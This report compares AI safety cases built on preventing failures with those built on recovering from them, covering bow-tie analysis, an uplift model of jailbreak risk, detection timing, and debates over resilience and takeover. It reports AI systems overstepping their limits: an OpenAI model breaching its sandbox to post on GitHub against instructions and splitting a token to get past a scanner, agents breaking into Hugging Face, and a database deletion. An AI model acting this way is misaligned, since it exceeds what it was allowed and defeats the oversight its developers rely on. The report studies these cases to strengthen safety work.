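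The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, which staff found in September, was a different kind of failure from the July incidents. Claude had deliberately been given access to real websites and misused an ordinary form. A filter for escapes and unexpected access wasn't designed to catch that, so preventing more incidents like July's would not necessarily have prevented the false tip.

In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is also improving its monitoring and plans to report more often on how its models behave, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). The suspension should prevent similar actions in these tests while it lasts. But staff can't use copies of websites to fully test how a model behaves on real ones, where customers will use it.

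It is unclear what has to happen before Anthropic restores internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company did set conditions for another of its measures, requiring each team it had reassigned to meet "security exit criteria" before going back to its previous work. A condition for internet access could be equally concrete. Anthropic could, for instance, require its monitors to block all of 300 planted attempts to submit a real form, which would suggest that they miss fewer than one in a hundred.

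### How organisations respond

Popchanovska and colleagues studied responses on a much larger scale, collecting 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and using one news article for each. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the post-incident actions reported in each article. The model found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident. It then sorted 6,893 of the remaining entries into 32 types of response, assigning up to five types to each.

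The table gives the range across the three databases, as a share of the sorted entries. An entry can appear in several rows.

| Reported response | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Courts, police, regulators or lawmakers took action | 34–45% |
| Someone investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| An organisation restricted or withdrew the system or its use | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or another financial or commercial measure | 13–16% |
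| The organisation responsible denied or avoided the problem | 3–4% |

Investigations were about two to three times as common as financial and commercial measures. The true share for compensation is probably lower than 13–16%, because that row also includes steps such as removing an app from a store. Leaving out the entries with no reported response also makes every share look higher. Retraining a model or adding a filter falls under other types, so the row for restrictions doesn't cover every change to a system.

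The low figure for denial is the least reliable, because news outlets may report on a company that publicly rejects blame but usually don't report on one that ignores a complaint. They also cover lawsuits more than quiet engineering work, so the real share of failures that lead to a repair could be much higher. The researchers counted promises along with completed actions and did not measure whether any response worked.

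The sorting seems reasonably consistent. Two people labelled 300 of the entries independently, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. In an earlier check, about 87% of the listed actions were faithful to the articles, and most errors came from dropped qualifications such as "allegedly".

### Remedies for people harmed

One case in the study shows that repairing a system is different from compensating the person it harmed. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. He paid full price and asked for the difference back. The airline said it would update the chatbot but didn't give him the refund. It later argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected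 this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

The order helped only the customer who brought the case. Suppose the chatbot had given 1,000 passengers the same wrong answer, each had lost C$600, and ten had won at a tribunal. The airline would have paid C$6,000 of the C$600,000 lost. To compensate everyone, it would have to search its chat records for the wrong answer and contact those passengers itself, including the many who never realised the chatbot was wrong.

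Large organisations can more easily ask for what they need. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives after the break-in and requested $100 million in computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack so others in the industry could study them. Releasing them could help companies that had no part in the incident, since they may have the same weaknesses and no way of knowing.

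## Safety cases built on prevention and on recovery

Before a company puts a repaired system back into service, it has to explain why the system is now safe enough. In several dangerous industries, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. British law also requires safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention them in their AI safety policies.

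### Claims and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

The pharmacy chain could write a small safety case for its chatbot, whose main claim might be that the chatbot will put no more than one customer a year in hospital. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to support such a broad claim. Decomposition divides it into narrower claims, for instance that the chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice and that staff quickly catch it when it does. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a testable one. The company can't test the chatbot on the questions customers will ask next year, so it uses 2,000 invented questions and argues that they resemble real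 ones.

The safety case also needs evidence that the test questions resemble the ones customers ask. If customers misspell drug names and the test questions don't, the conclusion may be wrong even if the test results are accurate. Safety engineers call a challenge like this a defeater, and a good safety case lists the known defeaters.

The evidence can also be too weak for the claim. If the chatbot answers all 2,000 questions safely, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about one answer in 670 is dangerous. If 400 people on blood thinners ask for advice each day, there could still be about 220 dangerous answers a year despite the perfect score. The company could test many more questions, or try to show that staff would catch a dangerous answer before anyone acted on it.

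### Barriers on both sides of a failure

Engineers often draw prevention and recovery as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle is the "top event". *Using our bowtie risk analysis*, from Australia's aviation safety regulator (CASA), describes it as the moment of losing control over a hazard. The threats that could cause the event are on the left, with preventive controls between them and the knot. The possible consequences are on the right, with recovery controls between the knot and them. *Chapter 14 Annex D*, from Australia's military aviation regulator (DASA), defines recovery controls as measures that eliminate a consequence or make it less severe after the top event.

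For the pharmacy, the top event is the chatbot giving dangerous advice. A careless edit to the system prompt is one threat on the left, and a colleague who checks every edit is a barrier against it. A customer with internal bleeding is a consequence on the right. The barriers on that side are a pharmacist who reads a sample of the answers every hour, a switch that turns the chatbot off, and a list of phone numbers for warning customers.

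*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) notes that the oil and gas, aviation and chemical industries have widely adopted bow-tie analysis. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposed it for AI developers and gave the example of a model that copies itself during training. The consequences on the right side of its diagram include nobody noticing the copying.

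Prevention and recovery barriers multiply each other's effect only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose pharmacy staff make ten careless edits a year, the colleague misses one in ten, and the pharmacist misses one in ten of the resulting failures. If the misses are unrelated, a failure gets past both barriers about once in ten years. But if the same person does both jobs and wrongly believes the painkillers are safe, that one mistake defeats both barriers, and a failure could get past them every year.

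Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 IBM developers to draw a bow-tie diagram for a risk that their own AI agents posed. The security team had already learned that one developer's agent had tried to delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders on a disk. The developers lacked mature controls to contain these risks. They often limited what their agents could do on their own, which also made the agents less useful, and they had no reliable way to tell whether their controls worked. The sample comes from one company, but the findings suggest that some teams would struggle to supply evidence for either side of the bow-tie.

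### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

In a prevention-centric safety case, the developer's main claim is that serious failures are very unlikely, so the case depends mostly on the left side of the bow-tie. In the simplest version, the developer argues that a model could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about hacking. In their example, the developer argues that the model can't make a person without technical expertise as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

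| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest ways for the model to help an attacker | Earlier research and review by outside experts | Some methods of attack are secret |
| The test tasks are a good substitute for real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill levels, and expert judgement | Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly, or separate scores hide what the skills can do together |
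| The model scores below an apprentice | Test results and an independent check of them | Someone ran the tests or read the results wrongly |
| The testers saw the best the model can do | Records of their efforts, including extra training and better tools | Attackers have better data or tools, or the model underperforms on purpose |
| New kinds of attack will not cause unacceptable harm | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline | Harm happens faster than anyone can respond, or the developer is reluctant to shut the model down |

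The test tasks are mostly "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. The developer starts with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If the premises are independent and a developer is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the whole argument is only about 77%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

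The premise about new kinds of attack relies on recovery, unlike the rest of the case, which is about prevention. No one can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to notice them and respond. Feakins and colleagues criticise this part of the template in particular because it attaches evidence to the claim without an argument to connect them. A developer with a monitoring team and an emergency procedure still has to explain why they would be fast enough.

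The argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm stops working as models improve. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote that such arguments were enough for existing models because those models weren't capable enough to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For hacking, these arguments no longer work for the leading models. No developer could honestly claim that a model was unable to hack if its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

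Developers still use the argument for other abilities. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the necessary work. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. For example, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that evidence since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model was incapable of such research in key fields. Anthropic's conclusion may therefore have been right even though its original case was weak.

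### A case that depends on recovery

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

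The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, filters questions and answers, and bans suspicious accounts. It also pays people to report jailbreaks and updates the assistant and its filters every 24 hours to resist new ones. Most of these safeguards are preventive, but Clymer and colleagues expect them to become less effective after release, when many more people start looking for weaknesses. The safety case is recovery-centric because it depends on the developer noticing this decline and correcting it in time.

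The main claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. It rests on three others:

- The assistant can raise the risk that far only by helping novices cause harm in one particular way.
- If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its policies, the risk from that kind of misuse will stay below the threshold.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as people can use the assistant.

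To keep the risk below the threshold, the developer has to correct dangerous weaknesses within one month. A cautious forecast based on its tests also has to put the risk one month ahead below the threshold.

#### The uplift model

The developer calculates the risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In each situation, the expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The uplift is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. One printed equation uses the unprotected assistant's success curve for the case with no assistant.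 This is probably a misprint, since it would make the uplift negative whenever the safeguards worked.

The model represents safeguards as a delay. A novice who makes five harmful requests a day needs 20 days to make 100. If getting around the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then.

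The inputs come from experts on the threat and from a red team, a group the developer pays to attack its safeguards. The experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how persistent people are, and their chance of success without the assistant. They also use tests of the unprotected assistant to estimate how much it would help and how many requests a novice would make each day. The red team measures how long it takes to get around the safeguards.

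The following figures are invented. They assume 20 attempts a year, half of which last one month and half six months.

| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success after one month | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success after six months | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.22 |

In this example, six months with the protected assistant are worth one month with the unprotected one. If a success causes $1 billion of damage, the unprotected assistant adds $1.1 billion of expected damage a year and the protected one adds $120 million. Whether $120 million is acceptable depends on the threshold, which is not part of the model.

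Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them cautious. For example, the model treats attempts as independent and spreads them evenly over the year, but a successful attack might inspire others.

#### Continuous testing and the one-month promise

The red team works through a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the misuse in question. Its members can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice would need answers in a particular order, so the test makes the safeguards look weaker than a novice would find them. Members earn more for getting past the safeguards and should have no financial stake in the developer. When a member does something that would lead to a ban, the developer adds to that person's score the time needed to get a new account.

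The developer follows three policies. First, it tests the assistant before release and doesn't release it if the risk is above the threshold. Second, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, sometimes for months at a time, and can search social media or buy jailbreaks on the dark web as an attacker would. Third, if the developer predicts from the tests that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

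To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that works for almost any request. In the simulation, all the safeguards fail at once, and novices who have already started an attempt continue as quickly as if the assistant had never had safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices need a long time to cause large-scale harm.

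The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, so it doesn't measure how much time a real developer would have. Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with very uncertain parameters, and they chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A widely shared jailbreak might well attract more people, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

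### The timing condition

Any safety case that relies on recovery has to satisfy the same condition:

detection latency + response time < time until harm passes the limit

In the simulation, the limit is a rate of expected harm per year, so the developer can pass it before anyone has been hurt.

Whether the example meets the condition depends on when the month begins, which Clymer and colleagues describe inconsistently. Their outline includes a promise of correction within one month of identifying that the risk is rising towards the threshold, but a footnote to that promise describes the month as the time needed to notice the risk and reduce it. If the month includes noticing the risk, the developer has two months to spare. If it starts at identification, whether the developer has enough time depends on how long identification takes.

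| Detection latency | Response time | Total | Compared with the three-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.5 months to spare |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | No time to spare |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month too late |

On this reading, the argument fails if detection takes longer than two months. The full version of the safety case has a third wording, in which the month starts when the developer identifies risk already above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues can't have intended this, because the developer would then act only after the risk had exceeded the threshold.

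The risk forecast has to cover the time a developer needs to notice and correct a problem. If noticing takes six weeks and correcting takes a month, the developer would have to forecast about ten weeks ahead and still find the risk below the threshold. In practice, this means keeping today's risk lower than a one-month forecast would require.

An average detection latency is not enough either. If staff find nine failures out of ten within a week and the tenth after three months, the average is about 15 days. Adding a month gives about 45 days, which is well within the limit, but the tenth failure still exceeds the limit by a month.

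Detection delays this long do occur. One of the Claude incidents described earlier went unnoticed for about three months, and the Office of Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught such incidents. The incidents occurred in tests and didn't involve jailbreaks, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic would notice a failing safeguard.

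### Where the argument can break

A safety case built on recovery assumes that the developer will notice the failure, act on it despite the drawbacks, and find a correction that works, and that the harm will build slowly enough for the developer to do this. The February *Risk Report* makes a similar argument about a real product, which allows a partial test of these premises.

#### Noticing the failure

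A red team can find only some of the jailbreaks that attackers find, and attackers have reasons to keep theirs private. Anthropic paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them. From May 2025 until the February report, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak for its strictest filters against chemical and biological weapons. Companies it hired to search the dark web found none either, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the places where people trade jailbreaks.

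Anthropic had also made searching past conversations for jailbreaks a lower priority, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. This may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it left Anthropic with one fewer way to discover a jailbreak that its users kept private.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors used Anthropic's models without these filters for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure, which was unrelated to jailbreaks, in August. A blog summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about who they are, so the danger was probably much lower than if the filters had been off for everyone. But eleven months is far longer than the two months allowed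 in the Clymer example.

The gap also shows a weakness in the claim that safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support that claim with the developer's policies and the judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's filters were off even though no outsider had removed them. A developer also needs evidence that its own staff haven't left a safeguard off by mistake.

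#### Acting despite the cost

The evidence that the hypothetical developer will act within a month is its own policy. This is weak evidence, because a company may write a policy when following it costs little and later have to follow it when a withdrawal would cost millions. Goemans and colleagues list the strong incentives against shutting down a model as a defeater and leave the developer to address it. A record of the company making expensive corrections on time would be more convincing, as would a rule that automatically restricts the model after 30 days unless someone outside the product team agrees to an extension.

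#### Making a correction that works

In the February report, Anthropic wrote that it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks found by outside testers and bounty hunters, but that they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Clymer and colleagues' answer to slow repairs is that the developer can restrict access if the safeguards still don't work. This works only if the developer controls every copy of the model.

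Restricting access stops further help but doesn't take back what people have already learned. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic expected highly effective, public universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At one day in five, someone who needed help on 60 separate days would need about 300 days to get it. But the interruptions would hardly affect someone who got a complete plan in a single session. Anthropic thinks such a session is much less useful than months of help, though it says it can't be confident of this.

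#### Having enough time

The last premise depends most on the type of harm. Anthropic expects non-experts to need weeks or months of guidance to make a biological weapon. In the Clymer example, an attempt takes at least two weeks. Clymer and coauthors warn that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. For much faster threats, they write that the developer "probably wouldn't be able to perform updates quickly enough", and they leave how to handle such threats as an open question.

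Agents can do serious damage in seconds. One at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The automated checks that Xiao and colleagues tested took longer than that, on average, to detect and repair an incident.

A developer can sometimes meet the timing condition by slowing the harm instead of speeding up the response, as PocketOS's hosting company did when it began delaying deletions. Delays also work for payments and bulk email, but not for stolen secrets, and some harm is irreversible however slowly it happens.

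### What evidence would support a recovery-centric case

The most direct evidence would come from drills. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise responding to new risks before release. In a useful drill, someone would plant a working jailbreak without telling the people responsible for finding it. The developer could then measure how long it takes to detect the jailbreak as well as how long it takes to respond, whereas a drill announced beforehand would only let it measure the response.

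Even if a team meets its deadline in all 20 of its drills, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so the developer would also need to publish latencies from real incidents, including the worst ones, and test its fallbacks under load. A written plan for the hospital described earlier, for example, might not have shown how few of the calls its staff could handle.

The published cases contain little of this evidence. The Clymer case is an example with a hypothetical developer, so it contains no measurements. Xiao and colleagues measured response times, but in laboratory tasks lasting seconds. They point out that security teams usually measure real incidents in days or months, so the figures aren't comparable.

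Anthropic's February report also describes its bug bounty and regular tests that send the same prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to see whether the filters block the same content. But its section on rapid response lists only the factors that affect how quickly the company acts, such as how widely known a jailbreak is. That section gives no deadline, and the report doesn't include how long the slow repairs took. Some of the missing figures may be in passages that Anthropic removed for public safety. Outside reviewers can partly make up for such gaps. METR (2026), for example, saw an unredacted version of a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

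Anthropic doesn't present these documents as safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company used the term "risk report" because it was describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had met a level set in advance. The distinction is honest, but without a limit nobody can check whether the company would respond in time to stay below it.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that a safety case can't replace a risk model. A risk model sets out the steps from a hazard to the resulting harm and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. The uplift model provides part of this for one kind of misuse. A developer would need other models for the other ways its assistant could cause harm.

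### Safety cases that change after incidents

A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong six months later. Feakins and colleagues argue that too many AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case during design and update it until they retire the system. A case that nobody updates can become what critics call "paper safety", a document for approving a decision somebody has already made.

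*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits Denney, Pai and Habli with the term "dynamic safety case", a safety case that engineers revise as evidence arrives from real use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to track safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who list possible challenges to each claim in advance and decide which events should trigger a review.

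For a case like the Clymer example, the list could look like this:

| Claim | Event that challenges it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice failing safeguards within two months | Someone finds a failure that is more than two months old | Search for similar failures and restrict access until monitoring improves |
| Staff correct a failure within one month | A jailbreak still works after 30 days | Turn off the affected capability |
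| The safeguards stay on | A test question gets past a filter that should block it | Close that route to the model until the filter works |
| Harm takes three months to pass the limit | Tests show that one session gives a novice most of the help they need | Shorten the deadlines |

Some of these events would reduce confidence in a claim without disproving it. The subjective-logic method calculates how much each new piece of evidence should change confidence in the whole argument. This helps with a single slow repair, which might be bad luck, but an eleven-month gap disproves a claim that staff notice failures within two months.

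Anthropic took a step in this direction in August. After the eleven-month gap came to light, it raised its February estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon, though not above "low". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad that the company had disclosed mistakes it didn't have to reveal. But Anthropic expects to publish these reports only every three to six months, and an argument that depends on a one-month correction needs revising much sooner.

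The early research on dynamic safety cases also left practical questions open, including how to define the monitors and how to respond when their results contradict a claim. A developer could respond by changing the claim instead of the system. For example, if it found that contractors' conversations had no filters, it could limit the claim to conversations with the public. The safety case would then be accurate again, but the contractors would still be using the model without filters.

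## How far safety can rest on recovery

A safety case that depends on recovery holds only if people catch and correct each failure before the harm passes a limit. The disagreement over how far to rely on recovery is older than AI. Some people think societies can handle AI largely by accepting small failures and getting better at dealing with them. Others think a few possible failures would leave nobody able to correct anything, so safety has to rest on preventing them.

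### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made the best-known case for recovery in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and learning from them. Keeping a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is an example of anticipation, while having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases is an example of resilience. Wildavsky thought modern governments relied far too much on anticipation.

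One of the three premises of his case is that nobody can foresee every failure. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that to prevent a harm, people need to know what it will be, how likely it is, and how to stop it without making things worse. People often know none of this, and money spent on the wrong danger is not available for the one that occurs. Resilience depends on resources useful in almost any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and communications.

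*Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky's book, repeats one of his examples. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. Wildavsky attributed the difference to wealth. But wealth also pays for stronger buildings, which are a form of anticipation, so the example supports both anticipation and recovery.

Another premise is that people learn about new technology by using it. Wildavsky wrote in *Trial Without Error* (1979), after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that "without error there is no learning" and that the steam engine would never have passed a test requiring proof of safety in advance.

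The remaining premise is that most harms are bounded. Wildavsky wanted the parts of a system to take risks so that the whole could adapt, which works only if one part can fail without bringing down the others. He therefore favoured a mix of energy sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. A decade before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner had accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that when the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

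That exception fits badly with the book's main rule. Short (1990) reports in the review *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. An unprecedented disaster meets neither condition, even if it would be permanent. Short also objects that damage to the natural world may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible.

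Martin Katzman reviewed the book for the Cato Institute in 1988. He admired it but thought good risk management used both strategies. He recommended anticipating the risks of familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences, and building a general capacity to respond to the risks of unfamiliar ones. That leaves out technologies that are both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) found the two approaches about equally suitable for unknown and catastrophic threats.

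### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this way of thinking to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people remaining in control. They also argue that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore want policies that help even if their own expectations are wrong.

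Their recommendations fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press
- building the capacity to respond, for instance by funding research and hiring technical experts in government
- preparing specific defences, such as early warning systems and rules on reporting failures
- spreading AI widely, through competition and open-weight models

They think people on both sides of the argument should be able to accept the first three groups. They admit that the fourth group could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans, harder to control.

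Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in defences outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so they would rather improve email filters and browsers than make the model refuse. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero.

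They also expect dangerous systems to reveal themselves early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. A system would have to behave well in minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one.

The Hugging Face attack does not fit this part of the argument well. Nobody had given the agents a more important job. They took the access themselves, and staff did not shut them down after an early alert. But the attack supports the recommendation to strengthen defences outside the model, since the target's own security monitoring detected the break-in first.

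### OpenAI's defence of iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a narrower case for learning from use. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at any intellectual task, to arrive in one sudden step. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models in steps helps safety. In an earlier post, OpenAI reported that people often misused its language models in different ways from those it had feared most.

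The 2025 post attributes OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019 to the older view. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its history. In fact, OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 during 2019, so it was being cautious and learning from release at the same time.

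OpenAI's best evidence comes from a model designed to work alone for long periods, which staff were using internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff told the model to post some results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Another time, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token in two and rejoined the halves when it needed them.

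OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. When staff replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

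This is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. It doesn't show that the public has to be exposed to them, because the users were OpenAI's own staff. The case also shows the limits of catching a failure quickly. OpenAI soon closed the GitHub submission, but other people had already copied the method. The company published its account on July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, a worse failure that it had missed while learning from these.

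### Removing hazards before limiting damage

Engineers have a standard order for dealing with hazards, and recovery comes near the end of it. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of course notes, gives four steps. Applied to the pharmacy's chatbot, they might look like this:

| Step | The pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | The chatbot answers questions about prices and opening hours, and sends questions about medicines to a pharmacist |
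| Make it less likely | A colleague checks every edit to the system prompt |
| Control it once it occurs | A pharmacist samples the answers and can switch the chatbot off |
| Reduce the damage | Staff keep phone numbers so that they can warn customers |

The first step makes the other three largely unnecessary, because a chatbot that never discusses medicines can't give dangerous advice about them. But if 400 people on blood thinners ask for advice each day and each conversation takes three minutes, pharmacists will spend 20 hours a day answering them. Wildavsky would add that some customers will guess rather than wait for a pharmacist.

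The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) classifies safeguards as inherent, passive, active or procedural. An inherent safeguard removes the hazard or reduces it until its consequences are tolerable. Most recovery measures are active or procedural, so they depend on a device or a person working properly after something has gone wrong. A pharmacist, for example, has to be alert, read the right answer and recognise the mistake.

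Leveson's disagreement with resilience engineers is partly about what counts as design. According to the blog post *Safe by design* (2020), Leveson treats an accident as evidence that the design failed to control a hazard, while many resilience engineers think design alone can't make a system safe. Erik Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", his name for how engineers now prevent accidents, with "Safety-II", which he offers as a basis for resilience. In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson replies that Safety-I bears little resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in the past 70 years. If she is right, the failures of Safety-I are a poor argument against prevention.

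Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, credits a systems approach to safety with large reductions in accident rates, particularly in aviation. That record supports prevention, but aviation's engineers also learned from decades of crashes, so Wildavsky could reasonably claim the same record as an example of trial and error.

The case for prevention assumes that people can identify the worst hazards early enough to remove them, and that removing a hazard is more dependable than responding to it. Its most important premise is that some failures destroy the means of recovery. For example, a failure could delete the backups or disable the government that would have organised the response.

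### Failures that allow no second try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can experiment safely only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. In their view, the same methods will eventually have to work on a system strong enough to do so, and if they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

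The argument holds only if developers can build such a system, methods that work on weaker systems may fail on it, it would then act against people, and people could not stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step towards extinction needs separate evidence. Even a worldwide disaster may leave survivors who can rebuild. Someone predicting extinction has to explain why people could not intervene effectively, adapt or survive.

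A risk can be speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be large, because the term means only that we don't know whether the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. Astronomers can track an asteroid for years before it arrives. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, research can narrow the uncertainty about a superintelligent AI, but only building one would settle the question.

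### A comparison of two designs

An invented comparison shows what the argument turns on. Design A is hard to break but also hard to repair. It fails once a year, and its operators recover 10% of any loss that can be recovered. Design B fails four times a year, but its operators recover 95%. Each failure puts 100 units of value at risk. Let q be the share of failures that are irreversible, so that the full 100 units are lost. The expected annual losses are:

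A: 1 × [100q + 90(1 − q)] = 90 + 10q

B: 4 × [100q + 5(1 − q)] = 20 + 380q

The two are equal when 70 = 370q, which makes q about 19%.

| Share of failures that are irreversible | Annual loss with A | Annual loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 20 |
| 10% | 91 | 58 |
| 19% | 92 | 92 |
| 30% | 93 | 134 |

B does better if fewer than about 19% of failures are permanent, even though it fails four times as often, and A does better above that share. The two sides mainly disagree about how large this share is. Someone who thinks nearly all AI failures resemble a bad answer or a deleted file will choose B, while someone who expects many of future systems' failures to be permanent will choose A.

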